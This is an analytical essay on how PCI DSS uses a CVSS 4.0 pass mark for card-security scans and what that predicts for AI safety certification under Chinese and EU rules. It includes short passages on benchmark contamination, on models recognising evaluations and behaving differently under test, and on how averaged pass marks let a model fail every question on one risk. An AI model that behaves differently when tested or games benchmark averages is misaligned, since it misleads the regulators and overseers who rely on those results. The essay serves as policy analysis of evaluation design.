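# A Severity Score as a Compliance Gate: What PCI DSS and CVSS Predict for AI Safety Certification

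## Severity scores, compliance and AI safety tests: the background

The Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard (PCI DSS) is a set of security rules for organisations that handle payment card data. It requires an outside company to scan each organisation's internet-facing systems at least once every three months. With few exceptions, the organisation fails if the scan finds any flaw that scores 4.0 or more out of 10 on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). The owners of CVSS built it to describe how severe a flaw is, and they advise against using the basic score alone to judge risk.

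A gate is a test whose result determines whether a product or organisation may proceed, and the pass mark is the score that separates a pass from a fail. The payment card industry has used such a gate for years. AI also has scored safety tests, and some developers and regulators already tie approval to the results. The card industry's experience suggests what might happen if a score were used the same way for AI, though the two cases differ in important ways.

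### How a flaw gets a number

A vulnerability is a flaw in a computer system that an attacker could use. Once someone makes a flaw public, it normally gets an entry in a shared catalogue called CVE, and security professionals call the flaw itself "a CVE". According to the CVE Program's *About CVE*, the catalogue has one record per vulnerability, and partner organisations around the world assign and publish the records. This lets a software maker, a scanning company and a shop's IT staff be sure they mean the same flaw.

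The identifier doesn't indicate how severe the flaw is, so an analyst rates that separately by answering a fixed set of questions, and a formula converts the answers into a score from 0 to 10. The base metrics cover the flaw's inherent characteristics, such as the damage an attacker could do to the confidentiality, integrity and availability of data. Other metrics cover factors that change over time, such as whether attack code is in circulation, or that vary between organisations. The vector is a line of text that records the answers in abbreviated form. FIRST, the US non-profit that owns CVSS, requires anyone who publishes a score to publish the vector too, so that others can see how the score was derived.

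The US National Vulnerability Database (NVD), run by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), is a main source of scores. The NVD's *Vulnerability Metrics* explains that its staff assess only the base metrics, so they publish base scores. In current versions of CVSS, a score of 0.1 to 3.9 is low, 4.0 to 6.9 is medium, 7.0 to 8.9 is high, and 9.0 or above is critical. The card industry's pass mark is 4.0, the bottom of the medium range.

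### Severity and risk

A base score describes how easily an attacker could exploit a flaw and how much damage would follow. The *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0 Consumer Implementation Guide*, from the CVSS SIG, which maintains the system, describes this as worst-case severity that isn't specific to any one system. The same flaw gets the same base score on a server that takes card payments and on one that displays opening hours. Risk is the harm that a particular organisation can expect, which also depends on whether anyone is attacking the flaw, where the affected machine sits and what other defences surround it.

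People on both sides of a dispute can confuse severity with risk. SecurityWeek's *Stop Using CVSS to Score Risk*, a column by a contributor to CVSS, describes a disagreement over a medical device with a flaw that scored 5.8. Researchers pointed out that an attacker could use the flaw to change a patient's dose and perhaps kill them. Manufacturers argued that a middling score might not call for an urgent fix. The columnist thought both sides were wrong to treat the score as a measure of danger to patients, because CVSS doesn't measure that.

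The gap is also large across the whole CVE catalogue. Risk Based Prioritization's online guide, *Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS)*, puts more than 96% of CVEs at 4.0 or above and more than half at 7.0 or above, while attackers have exploited about 5%. Even if every exploited flaw scored at least 4.0, the pass mark, about 18 in every 19 flaws at or above that mark would have no known exploitation. Flaws visible from outside on a shop's web server may well attract more attackers than average, but a mark that almost every flaw reaches can do little to separate urgent flaws from the rest.

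Adding information about attacks to the score is of limited help. In the same guide's example under CVSS 3.1, a flaw that scores 9.8 when reliable attack code exists still scores 9.0 when nobody has shown that an attack works. Each score also covers only one flaw. The PCI Security Standards Council's *Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard* (2024) warns that several low or medium flaws on one system can add up to a high or critical risk, and that a flaw that looks minor now may become serious later.

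### A score as advice and a score as verdict

That standard has twelve principal requirements and covers merchants, payment processors, banks and other firms whose systems could affect the security of card data. It is not a law. The card brands and the acquirers (the banks that handle card payments for merchants) decide who must comply and who must prove it.

PCI DSS uses CVSS in two ways. First, each organisation must rank newly announced vulnerabilities by the risk they pose to it. The PCI Security Standards Council suggests the CVSS score as one possible criterion, along with alerts from emergency response teams, the software maker's own classification and the type of system affected, but somebody in the organisation still has to make and defend the decision. Second, the score serves as a threshold for external scans, which generally pass only if they find nothing at 4.0 or higher, according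 to the council's FAQ entry *Can entities be PCI DSS compliant if they have performed vulnerability scans*. For internal scans, the organisation resolves flaws according to its own ranking.

The standard also requires penetration tests, in which a skilled person tries to break in. The PCI Security Standards Council's *Vulnerability Scans & Approved Scanning Vendors* (2024) compares a scan to turning a doorknob to see whether the door is locked, and a penetration test to picking the lock. The council says that a penetration test has no pass or fail. The best outcome is a list of weaknesses that the organisation did not know about, and a test that finds nothing usually reflects badly on the tester. The standard therefore uses one score to decide compliance and another as guidance, and it also requires a test that produces no score.

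There is a fair case for letting a severity score decide compliance. An organisation that ranks its own flaws can rank them conveniently low, and a bank with thousands of merchants cannot check the reasoning of each. An external score is easy to check and applies to everyone alike.

### The AI counterparts

A frontier AI system is one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time. A safety benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule for measuring a harmful ability or behaviour of a model. For example, a tester might send a model 1,000 requests for dangerous help and report the share that it refuses. A safety framework is a developer's published set of rules for judging and limiting severe risks from its models. It can specify which test results lead to extra safeguards or a delay.

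A single number has much the same appeal in AI evaluation. In their summer 2026 essay *Escaping AI's Measurement Trap*, Gasser, Mayer-Schönberger and Marco observe that regulators want definite thresholds, the public wants clear judgements and buyers want ratings they can compare. They object that safety, robustness and fairness need not move together, so a combined score can rise while one of them gets worse.

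Like a base score, a benchmark result also leaves out context. It describes a model under test conditions, without accounting for how many people will use the model, which tools they will connect it to or who might want to misuse it. In card security, one can at least compare the scores with records of real attacks, which is where the 5% figure comes from. Gasser and colleagues cite a March 2026 NIST report which found that monitoring of AI after release remains underdeveloped, so there is much less evidence on whether AI tests before release match behaviour in use.

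### The Goodhart effect

A measure can lose its accuracy once people stand to gain from its value. The economist Charles Goodhart noticed this in Britain's attempts to manage its money supply after 1971. Goodhart (1984), in *Problems of Monetary Management*, a reprint of a 1975 conference paper, wrote that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once someone puts pressure on it "for control purposes". Suppose a central bank sees that one measure of money moves with inflation and starts to control that measure. Financial institutions then devise new kinds of asset that fall outside it. The measure stays on target but is no longer a good guide to inflation. McIntyre (2000), in a note on the origins of Goodhart's law, attributes the law to how easily institutions can devise such assets.

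Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law*, set out a model that fits a gate closely. A regulator cares about a goal, G, but can observe only a measure, M. It picks a threshold, c, and admits whatever has M ≥ c. They then separate four ways in which the link between M and G can fail:

- Selection picks up error along with quality. If M is G plus random noise, the cases with the highest M tend also to have had lucky noise. Where G and the noise follow independent bell curves of equal width, a product that scores two points above average is, in expectation, only one point above average in what matters.
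- Selection pushes into extreme territory, where a relationship that held for ordinary cases no longer does.
- The regulator's own intervention changes the causes that tied M to G.
- Somebody with different aims works on M, or on something that the regulator had assumed would stay fixed.

Only the last of these involves gaming, so a gate can give misleading results even when everyone involved is honest. Audits and penalties can discourage cheating, but they don't reduce noise.

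### Six predictions

Six effects should follow when firms need to pass an assessment that has a fixed pass mark and a score that measures something narrower than risk. If the comparison holds, the same effects should appear in AI certification.

1. Work moves towards what the pass mark counts. A merchant with a 4.2 that nobody attacks and a 3.8 that somebody does must fix the 4.2 to pass its scan, and may leave the other. An AI developer would put its effort into the behaviours that the benchmark measures.
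2. Technical detail disappears from decisions. The vector records why a flaw got its score, but the verdict needs only the number, and people who act on the verdict have little reason to read further.
3. Disputes gather around the pass mark. Getting a score down from 4.0 to 3.9 reverses the result, while getting one down from 9.8 to 9.0 achieves nothing.
4. The gate rewards lenient testers and narrow test scope. A merchant picks its own scanning company from the council's approved list. A company that finds less is easier to pass with, and a system that nobody scans cannot fail.
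5. Exceptions multiply. A rigid rule produces some results that nobody wants to defend, and each of them needs a way round. The PCI Security Standards Council already lets a firm whose rescans keep turning up new flaws combine several reports in place of one clean scan.
6. The gate inherits every fault of the score's source. When a software maker announces a flaw but gives no details, the National Vulnerability Database assumes the worst and assigns 10.0. A merchant could then fail because of missing information.

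Any of these predictions could turn out false. If merchants fixed the most-attacked flaws first regardless of their scores, or if disputed scores were spread evenly along the scale, that would be evidence against the corresponding prediction.

### Where the comparison strains

A merchant has almost no influence over the severity score that can make it fail a scan. The National Vulnerability Database's analysts use only public material, and they give a flaw the same score for every organisation that has it. The merchant can influence who scans and, within the council's rules, what they scan. An AI developer often runs the benchmark itself, so it controls the tester, the scope and the score. Lenient testing and narrow scope should therefore be bigger problems in AI. Open disputes about the pass mark may be rarer, because a developer that can adjust the prompts and rerun the test before publishing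 doesn't need to argue about the result with anyone else.

CVSS also scores individual flaws, whereas a benchmark scores the whole product. To pass a scan, a merchant has to deal with every flaw scored 4.0 or above, which is a real improvement even if sometimes a trivial one, and other repairs can't make up for a flaw that remains. Benchmarks commonly average results, so in the invented test above, a model that refuses 990 of the 1,000 requests scores 99% whether the ten it answered were nearly harmless or the worst in the set. This strengthens the prediction about lost detail, because a developer can't tell from a score of 99% what to repair, while a merchant that fails a scan gets a report recommending a repair for each vulnerability.

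The largest difference is probably that a developer can train a model on the test. Gasser and colleagues note that OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 disclosed that several standard benchmarks had accidentally entered the training data, and that the report on Meta's Llama 2 and later analyses identified similar contamination. Patching a vulnerability scored 4.2 removes a security flaw, whereas training on test questions may improve little beyond the answers to those questions. AI developers would therefore probably have a stronger incentive to work on whatever the pass mark counts, and the resulting gains would be less trustworthy. Errors in the test would also do more damage, because a developer that trains a model on a faulty answer key builds the errors into its product.

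A model's parameters normally stay fixed during a test, and the adaptation comes when the developer trains the next version. Gasser and colleagues therefore overstate the general case when they write that models learn from an evaluation while it is under way. Their point that frontier models can recognise an evaluation is sounder, and more troubling for a gate, because a model that recognises a test may behave differently during it without any instruction from the developer. A flaw in a merchant's web server cannot detect that it is being tested.

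Two of the predictions look weaker for AI, at least for now. A mistake in the database that scores vulnerabilities spreads widely because a great many merchants rely on it, but a fault in an AI benchmark affects only the developers that use it, until a regulator makes a single test compulsory. Exceptions may also be harder to see in AI. A merchant has to ask for one because it cannot amend PCI DSS, but a developer that wrote its own safety framework can change the rule instead, and a count of formal exceptions would miss that.

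## How a card-security scan is passed or failed

Under Requirement 11.3.2 of PCI DSS, the quarterly external scan must be done by an Approved Scanning Vendor (ASV), a company that the PCI Security Standards Council has tested and listed. The requirement contains no pass mark but refers to a separate manual, the ASV Program Guide, which contains the 4.0 rule and its exceptions. Most of the procedure dates from the first edition, the PCI Security Standards Council's *Payment Card Industry (PCI) Approved Scanning Vendors Program Guide* (2010), and later council documents confirm or refine its main rules.

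The current version of PCI DSS is 4.0.1, from June 2024. According to the PCI Security Standards Council's *Request for Comments (RFC) Instructions* (2026), the council collected comments from 3 June to 20 July 2026 to help it decide whether to revise the standard. Three days after the deadline, Malone (2026), in *Mapping PCI DSS v4.0.1 to the NIST Cybersecurity Framework 2.0*, announced new guidance that still used version 4.0.1. The newest version of CVSS is also numbered 4.0, but this is unrelated to the pass mark.

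### Choosing what to scan

The merchant decides what the ASV scans. Under the council's 2010 guide, the merchant must supply every internet-facing address and domain name that is part of, or provides a path into, the part of its network that holds card data. This covers more than the checkout page, because an email server or staff internet access can also give outsiders a way in. The merchant can leave out systems it has isolated from the card data, either physically or by blocking traffic between the two.

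The ASV also checks for systems that the merchant did not list. It looks up the address behind each domain, tries common names such as "www" and "mail", and follows redirects from one site to another. If it finds an unlisted system, it asks the merchant whether the system belongs in the scan. If the merchant says no, the ASV does not scan it. The report's cover sheet gives the number of systems excluded this way, but that number does not affect the verdict. If criminals later steal card data through a system that the merchant left out, the merchant is responsible, which could be very expensive.

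Many small shops share a server with the hosting company's other customers, and a weakness in one site can expose the others. The hosting company can pass a scan of its own and give its customers proof that it passed, or it can take part in each customer's scan. Either way, the shop has to make sure there is a passing scan.

With version 4 of PCI DSS, the council also extended the ASV scan requirement to merchants that use SAQ A, a short self-assessment form for those that leave card handling to outside firms. The PCI Security Standards Council's *ASV Resource Guide* (2024) attributes the change to breaches that were hitting such merchants "at alarming rates".

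### Running the scan

A company must pass a test before it can sell these scans. The PCI Security Standards Council's *Become an ASV* describes a test network into which the council has deliberately put flaws and faulty settings. The applicant scans the network from outside and reports what it finds. A council representative also holds a mock client call to see whether the applicant can work out the right scope. Approved companies repeat the test every year.

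A scan runs over the internet and must do no damage. The ASV must not try to crash a machine, flood a connection or guess passwords until an account locks. Its software checks which services accept connections, identifies the operating system and programs behind them where it can, and checks whether these have known flaws. Because the ASV doesn't break in, it infers some flaws, for instance from a program's version number. The council's 2010 guide requires ASVs to score a suspected flaw the same as a confirmed one, so a merchant can fail because of a flaw it may not have.

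The merchant must also stop its own defences from interfering with the scan. Many networks have an intrusion prevention system, which blocks traffic that looks hostile, as a scan does. The merchant sets this system to record the ASV's traffic without blocking it. If the system blocks the scan anyway, the ASV must fail it as inconclusive. The council reasons that a flaw behind a blocking system stays unrepaired and becomes dangerous if that system changes or fails. This is sensible, but the scan then leaves out a defence that may be lowering the merchant's actual risk, much as a base score does.

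### From score to verdict

The ASV then looks up a score for each finding. The security company Praetorian builds these rules into its scanning product, and Praetorian's *PCI ASV CVSS Scoring Engine and Pass/Fail Gate* gives the order in which the Program Guide ranks the sources:

1. the National Vulnerability Database's score under CVSS 3.1
2. its score under CVSS 3.0
3. its score under CVSS 2.0
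4. the ASV's own calculation under CVSS 3.1

The ASV uses the first score available, even if another is higher. CVSS 4.0 is not in the sequence, so if a flaw has only a CVSS 4.0 score, the ASV has to work out a 3.1 score itself. It does the same for flaws outside the public catalogue. Qualys, another scanning company, also assigns its own score when a flaw has no CVE, according to its *Reasons for PCI Compliance Status*. In these cases, the score comes from the company the merchant has hired, even though it looks like an external fact.

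A finding with a CVSS score of 4.0 or above normally fails. One failed finding fails the machine it is on, and one failed machine fails the whole scan, so a merchant with 200 servers can fail because of a single flaw on one of them.

Some findings fail without any score. The council's 2010 guide listed these automatic failures:

- an operating system that its maker no longer supports
- a database that anyone on the internet can reach
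- factory-set accounts and passwords
- backdoors and other malicious software
- SSL 2.0 or older, an obsolete way of encrypting web traffic
- a name server that gives strangers its full list of the network's addresses
- four kinds of flaw in web applications: SQL injection (slipping database commands into a web form, for example), cross-site scripting, directory traversal and header injection

Praetorian counts nine classes of failure in the rules it implements. The Qualys page extends the first item from unsupported operating systems to unsupported software in general. These failures cover problems that the scores can miss, because a CVE describes a flaw in a published product, and a merchant's own mistake, such as leaving a factory password unchanged, may not have one.

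Merchants also benefit from an exemption for denial-of-service flaws, which let an attacker crash or block a system. If a flaw does only that, the ASV must not count it as a failure, however high its score. The PCI Security Standards Council explains in an FAQ entry, *How would an identified Denial of Service (DoS) vulnerability affect a company's...* (2012), that such a flaw is irrelevant to PCI DSS if losing the system would not expose card data. PCI DSS exists to protect that data, so it does not cover the sales a shop may lose while offline.

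To apply this exemption, the ASV has to check the CVSS vector as well as the score, because the vector's entries for confidentiality and integrity must both be "None". The prediction that technical detail disappears from decisions should therefore exclude cases where a rule depends on that detail.

Finally, under the 2010 guide, an ASV may replace the database's score with its own if it reports both scores and explains the difference. The PCI Security Standards Council (2017), answering a question about an ageing encryption method, added that an ASV may lower a rating when it can confirm that the risk is lower in a particular environment. The ASV must examine that customer's systems and controls, and may not rely on general trends. A customer's circumstances can therefore affect the score, but only when somebody argues for it, and an ASV that wants to please a customer has some room to score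 leniently.

The council's first guide already contained all these kinds of exception, which fits poorly with the prediction that exceptions multiply over time. The council seems to have known from the start that a threshold alone would produce both unwanted passes and unwanted failures.

### Disputes and compensating controls

A merchant that disagrees with a result disputes it with the ASV. Under the council's 2010 guide, the merchant may not send the dispute to the council. In the most common case, a scanner reads an old version number and reports a flaw, but the merchant has already installed a patch that fixed the flaw without changing the number. To clear this false positive, the merchant submits evidence such as configuration files or lists of installed patches, notes when, where and how it obtained them, and attests that they are accurate.

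When a merchant disputes a finding, the Approved Scanning Vendor (ASV) checks the claim remotely if it can, and otherwise evaluates the merchant's documents. The ASV may not delete the dispute from the report, and it must name the engineer who handled it. The merchant has to submit the dispute again every quarter, even if nothing has changed.

ASVs must investigate false positives scored 4.0 or above, but the council only encourages them to investigate those scored lower. Merchants have little reason to dispute the lower ones, which don't fail the scan. Disputes over how severe a flaw is should cluster around the pass mark, as predicted, but disputes over whether a flaw exists should not, because a false positive scored 9.8 fails the scan just as one scored 4.0 does.

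A merchant can also admit the flaw and point to a compensating control, which is a safeguard that reduces the risk in another way. The ASV must still scan for the flaw, but it also assesses whether the safeguard is relevant and deals with the risk, and records its conclusion. The merchant can therefore cite the intrusion prevention system it had to set aside for the scan as a compensating control afterwards, when someone can examine what the system does.

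PCI DSS also allows compensating controls more broadly, when an organisation cannot meet a requirement as written. An assessor judges these controls as part of the organisation's compliance assessment. The PCI Security Standards Council gives the example of a flaw that the software maker has not yet fixed. The organisation could separate that part of its network, let only the devices that need the vulnerable connection reach it, and monitor all traffic to it. The organisation must have a legitimate and documented constraint, and the controls must go beyond what PCI DSS already requires for the same item. Controls added now cannot make up for a past lapse, such as a scan that a merchant forgot two quarters ago.

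### Repair, rescan and signature

After a failed scan, the merchant makes the required repairs and the ASV scans again until the merchant passes. The council's 2010 guide recommended starting with flaws scored 10.0 and working down to 4.0. It called this a "risk-based approach", although the order depends only on severity.

The merchant and the approved scanning vendor (ASV) then each sign an attestation. The merchant attests that the scan covered everything it should have and that any evidence it gave in a dispute was accurate. It also acknowledges that the result covers only the external scanning requirement. The ASV attests that it followed the guide and reviewed the report. Under the 2010 rules, the result expires 90 days after the scan.

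The full report lists each flaw and each affected machine. Its one-page cover sheet omits these lists and gives the overall verdict, the number of machines scanned, the number of failing flaws and the number of systems that the merchant declared out of scope. Under the guide, the merchant's bank or the card brand could accept the cover sheet alone, and merchants were instructed to submit only passing reports. A bank could therefore learn that a merchant had passed without learning which flaws the ASV had found along the way or how long they had been open. The evidence for the prediction about lost detail is fairly strong here, because the organisation that relies on the verdict can do without the detail that the merchant's technicians need for repairs.

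At a merchant's first assessment, one recent passing scan is enough if the merchant has a written policy of scanning every three months and a rescan shows that it has corrected the flaws found. From the following year, it needs a passing scan every three months.

### One scan with four findings

A hypothetical online shop has one web server. The ASV finds two flaws that each leak a little information about the server, one easy to exploit and one hard. It also finds a flaw that lets anyone on the internet crash the server but not read or change data, and an operating system that its maker no longer supports.

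| Finding | Score | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information leak, hard to exploit | 3.7 | Pass | Below 4.0; repair is optional |
| Information leak, easy to exploit | 5.3 | Fail | At or above 4.0 |
| Denial of service only | 7.5 | Pass | Exempt, because confidentiality and integrity are both "None" |
| Unsupported operating system | None needed | Fail | Automatic failure |

The scan fails as a whole. To pass, the shop has to fix the easy leak and move to a supported operating system, unless it can persuade the ASV that a finding is false or that a compensating control addresses it. The shop doesn't have to act on the finding with the highest score. The operating system finding has no score but is probably the most expensive to fix.

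The order in which the ASV consults sources could change the first result. Suppose the hard leak scored 3.7 under CVSS 3.1 and 4.3 under CVSS 2.0. The ASV consults version 3.1 first, so the shop passes. If the database had only the older score, the shop would fail because of the same leak.

After the repairs, the shop passes the rescan with the vulnerabilities scored 3.7 and 7.5 still on its server. It can leave both there as long as their scores and the rules stay the same, but an attacker can still take the shop offline.

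### Inside the network, the organisation ranks its own risks

The same easy leak could be treated differently on a machine inside the shop's network. PCI DSS also requires internal scans every three months, but an ASV doesn't have to run them, and a score of 4.0 has no special meaning. The shop's own staff can run the scans if they are qualified and reasonably independent of the systems they test. A network administrator, for example, should not be responsible for scanning the network.

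For an internal scan, the organisation ranks flaws by risk itself, under Requirement 6.3.1. It must resolve flaws it ranks as high-risk or critical, and install patches for critical flaws within a month of the patches' release. It decides how soon to address each lower-ranked flaw by writing an analysis of what the flaw threatens and how likely or harmful an attack would be. Since 31 March 2025, the council has required organisations to handle lower-ranked flaws this way, and has required most internal scans to use a login, which exposes many flaws that no external scan can find. An internal scan therefore tends to find more flaws than an external one, and the organisation has far more say over how to handle them.

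*Vulnerability Management for PCI DSS*, a set of slides by Kandyce Young, a senior technical product manager at the council, compares the rules for external and internal scans. For external scans, everything that scores above 3.9 must be fixed. For internal scans, Young writes that "Severity ≠ Risk without context", and gives the example of a worn and damaged tyre that turns out to be the spare, lying in a garage. She recommends using the list of Known Exploited Vulnerabilities to check whether attackers have already exploited a flaw, and the Exploit Prediction Scoring System to estimate how likely they are to do so soon.

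The external and internal scan rules come from the same organisation, but only the internal rules distinguish severity from risk. This difference may be reasonable. Young notes that internet-facing systems carry more risk, and few of them are in settings where a severe flaw matters little, so ignoring context probably loses less there. The external result also has to satisfy a bank, which can check a number more easily than an argument. The drawback is that a merchant with a good argument for leaving a vulnerability scored 5.3 unfixed has to win a dispute, whereas inside its network it could simply document the decision.

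PCI DSS has a more general alternative to fixed rules, called the customised approach. An organisation can meet a requirement's stated objective with a control of its own design if it analyses the risk, tests the control and gives an assessor the evidence. The PCI Security Standards Council excludes the quarterly ASV scan from this approach, so a merchant cannot replace the scan with a better way of finding flaws, however good the evidence.

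The exclusion doesn't cover external scans after a significant change, such as a new server. Requirement 11.3.2.1 explicitly sets the 4.0 mark for these scans, but it allows the customised approach, and any qualified and independent tester can run them. An organisation could in principle design a risk-based alternative, but the fixed mark would apply again at its next quarterly scan. The council seems more concerned with keeping the outside tester than with keeping the fixed mark.

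### Who makes merchants comply

The council writes the rules and approves the ASVs, but leaves enforcement to Visa, Mastercard and the other card brands, which run their own compliance programmes, set the deadlines and decide on fines. A merchant normally deals with its acquirer and sends its scan results wherever the acquirer or brand directs.

Mastercard's *Semiannual PCI Newsletter* (2024) reported that the company had widened the criteria for exempting merchants from validating PCI DSS compliance under its Site Data Protection Program. An exempt merchant may face no scan deadline from Mastercard, even though the text of PCI DSS hasn't changed.

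Where PCI DSS conflicts with national or state law, the law prevails. For most merchants, though, the pressure to comply comes from a contract with a bank, and the bank mainly wants a valid pass.

### Where the 4.0 came from

PCI DSS adopted CVSS before the first ASV guide was published. FIRST's *CVSS v3.1 User Guide* dates the adoption of CVSS 2.0 to September 2007. It overstates the rule's scope, implying that no merchant's computer could have a flaw scored 4.0 or higher. The council's 2010 guide required that threshold only for quarterly external scans and recommended it for other scans.

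That guide gives no reason for choosing 4.0. It explains that a common scoring system and a single database should make ASVs consistent. This is a good argument for sharing a score, but it would support a threshold of 3.0 or 7.0 equally well. The guide replaced two earlier documents, *Technical and Operational Requirements for ASVs* and *Security Scanning Procedures*. If the council ever published its reasoning, it probably did so in one of those or in another document from the same years.

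The most likely explanation is that the council adopted an existing boundary. Under CVSS 2.0, as in later versions, the National Vulnerability Database starts its medium band at 4.0. The guide's table uses the same boundary and puts "Fail" beside medium and high. The council may have decided little more than that low-severity flaws were acceptable. The version of PCI DSS then in force did not yet reflect even that decision. It gave "no urgent, critical, or high vulnerabilities" as an example of a satisfactory scan, which, read literally, would have let medium flaws through.

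Because the council gave no reason for setting the mark at 4.0, nobody can tell whether it is right. If the council had said it wanted to catch, for example, nine in ten of the flaws that attackers use, researchers could test 4.0 against records of attacks and recommend a better number. The mark has stayed at 4.0 while the preferred scores have moved from CVSS 2.0 to CVSS 3.1, which calculates them differently. The invented shop's first finding would have failed under the old scores but passes under the new ones, although the leak is the same.

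## Where AI safety scores decide approval

Of the main AI regimes in place in December 2026, only China's has a numerical pass mark that an outside body set for every developer. The European Union expects developers to set their own limits and stay within them. In the United States, state laws and a White House accord mostly commit developers to publishing plans, following them and hiring auditors.

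What matters most for the comparison with payment cards is what happens after a bad result, and on that basis the regimes fall into three types:

- A numerical gate has a pass mark set in advance, and the score decides the result. The card industry's external scan is one.
- A gate that rests on judgement can also stop a product, but somebody has to weigh the evidence and decide whether the risk is acceptable.
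- A duty to test or disclose makes a developer run tests, publish a plan or hire an auditor, but no particular result prevents a release.

### China's pass marks

Companies in China must carry out a security assessment and file with the authorities before they offer the public a generative AI service that could shape opinion or mobilise people. Article 17 of the Interim Measures for generative AI has imposed this duty since August 2023. The details are in *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (TC260-003, 2024), a technical document from TC260, the national committee for cybersecurity standards. SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards, describes the document as establishing a clear standard for the Article 17 assessment.

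A national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, followed on 1 November 2025. Its full text, the State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), keeps the same main numbers:

| What the assessor tests | Minimum size | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| The model's outputs | Bank of 2,000 questions; at least 1,000 drawn for each method of checking | At least 90% acceptable |
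| Questions the model should refuse | Bank of 500; at least 300 drawn | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the model should answer | Bank of 500; at least 300 drawn | At most 5% refused |
| Training data, checked by people | 4,000 items | At least 96% acceptable |
| Training data, checked by software | 10% of the data | At least 98% acceptable |

Under the 2024 document, the assessor has people read one sample of outputs, uses software to search a second for keywords, and runs a classifier (a model trained to sort text into categories) on a third. Each sample must reach 90%. The 2025 standard combines the two software checks into one. TC260 gives no reason for choosing 90%, so this pass mark has the same weakness as the card industry's 4.0.

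The two refusal tests are sensibly paired, because a developer could pass the first by making its model refuse almost everything, but the model would then fail the second. The questions a model should answer must include some on China's political system, history and customs, which a nervous developer might otherwise block altogether.

An output is acceptable if it contains none of 31 listed risks. Eight come under "socialist core values" and include inciting people to overthrow the state and promoting terrorism or pornography. Nine are forms of discrimination. The rest cover commercial violations, harm to other people's rights, and wrong or useless answers in sensitive services such as medical information. TC260 also tells companies to pay attention to AI that might deceive humans, copy itself or help make biological weapons, but it sets no test or pass mark for these dangers. China's numerical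 gate therefore mostly controls content and leaves out the severe risks that American and European developers' safety frameworks mainly address.

Because the pass marks apply to averages, a model can pass while failing every question about one serious risk. Suppose a company writes the minimum of 50 output questions about terrorism and extremism for its bank of 2,000. A random draw of 1,000 would contain about 25 of them. A model that failed all 25 and passed everything else would score 97.5%. The model might also pass the refusal test. With the minimum of 20 terrorism questions in a bank of 500, a draw of 300 would contain about 12, and a model that answered those 12 but refused the rest would have a refusal rate of 96%.

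### Who sets and marks the Chinese test

The company builds the question banks itself. It has to cover every listed risk and update the banks at least once a month, but the minimum numbers for the 31 risks add up to only 1,130 of the 2,000 output questions. The company can choose which risks the other 870 address and how hard the questions are, so two companies could both report 93% after taking very different tests.

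The company may run the assessment itself or hire someone else. If it does the work in-house, its legal representative, the manager in charge of the assessment and the manager in charge of the legal review must all sign the report, although one person may fill two of these roles. The signatures at least show who is responsible if the report is false.

GB/T 45654-2025 also suggests that developers build a bank of questions that provoke risky outputs, use it to improve the model and then test the model again. This is a reasonable way to make a model safer, but the provisions on question banks and output tests do not require the training questions to differ from the assessment questions. A company could follow the advice in good faith and get a score that mostly reflects practice on the same questions.

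Officials also test models themselves. The Financial Times reported in July 2024 that the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, was putting batches of questions to companies' models as part of a compulsory review. A company's own score is therefore less decisive than it would be under the standards alone, and companies have a reason to prepare for questions they did not write.

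### What happens when a Chinese service falls short

A company that misses a pass mark is not automatically rejected. Under the 2024 document, the assessor marks each provision as "conforms", "does not conform" or "not applicable". If the company met the same safety goal in another way, it can explain how and supply proof. If its measures failed, it has to describe them and set out a plan for meeting the requirement later. A report with some failures concludes that the company has partially met the requirements, and TC260 does not specify what the regulator should do next.

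The option to prove that another measure works resembles the compensating controls that PCI DSS allows. The option to submit a plan is more lenient, since a merchant cannot pass its PCI DSS scan by promising to fix a flaw later. In practice, the regulator may well demand more than the document requires. A company also has a strong commercial reason to complete the filing, because TC260 requires services that run on another company's foundation model (a large general model that other firms adapt) to use one that its developer has filed.

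The 2025 standard makes the 90% rule for outputs more prominent by stating it as a requirement in the main text. The refusal rates and the training-data rates appear in an appendix marked "for reference". For each item in the appendix, the assessor lists several expected results, and the item normally complies only if the service achieves all of them.

The standard is formally voluntary, since the "T" in "GB/T" means "recommended". But the assessment and filing are compulsory, and supporting them is one of the standard's stated purposes. A company that ignored the standard would presumably have to persuade the regulator that its own method was as good. The Georgetown University research centre that published the English translation is unsure how far the authorities can enforce the stricter measures, because Chinese AI companies compete fiercely and release new models quickly.

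### The European Union: developers write their own limits

The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning roughly the most advanced models on the market. These providers have to evaluate their models, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. The Act uses a number to decide who has these duties. It presumes that a model carries systemic risk if training it takes more than 10^25 arithmetic operations, regardless of how the model performs on a safety test.

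The main guide to meeting the duties is the Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted for the European Commission in 2025. Its safety chapter, available as the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, sets no common pass mark. Each developer that signs the Code agrees to write a safety framework and, for most kinds of severe risk, to define risk tiers. The tiers must be measurable and describe what a model can do, and at least one must lie beyond the model's present abilities.

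As a hypothetical example, a developer worried about cyberattacks might define a tier as the ability to break into a well-defended company network without expert help. It might build 50 practice networks and decide that a model reaches the tier if it breaks into 25. The Code also requires a safety margin, because tests can understate what a model can do and safeguards can fail. The developer might therefore treat the model as having reached the tier once it breaks into 15. The developer would choose all three numbers.

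A model can reach a tier without failing. The framework must describe the safeguards the developer will add at each tier, and the developer then decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. The developer may estimate that risk as a probability and a sum of money, or with a word such as "moderate". This estimate is closer to actual risk than a CVSS base score because it accounts for the safeguards, but outsiders will find it much harder to check.

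If the developer finds the risk unacceptable, it must not proceed. It has to hold back, restrict or withdraw the model as necessary, add safeguards and assess the risk again. This is a real gate, although the developer decides whether the model passes. The developer sends a report to the EU's AI Office, which supervises these models, by the time the model goes on the market, and in some cases can send the full version up to 15 business days later. It doesn't have to wait for the office to approve the report.

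Having to define tiers in advance makes it harder for developers to loosen their limits just before a release. CSET, the Georgetown centre that translated the Chinese standards, argues that it stops them, but developers can update their frameworks if they record what changed and why, and the first version need only be final two weeks before the model goes on the market. By then, a developer could already have most of its test results. The main safeguard against developers choosing limits to fit those results is that the AI Office can see the changes and ask about them.

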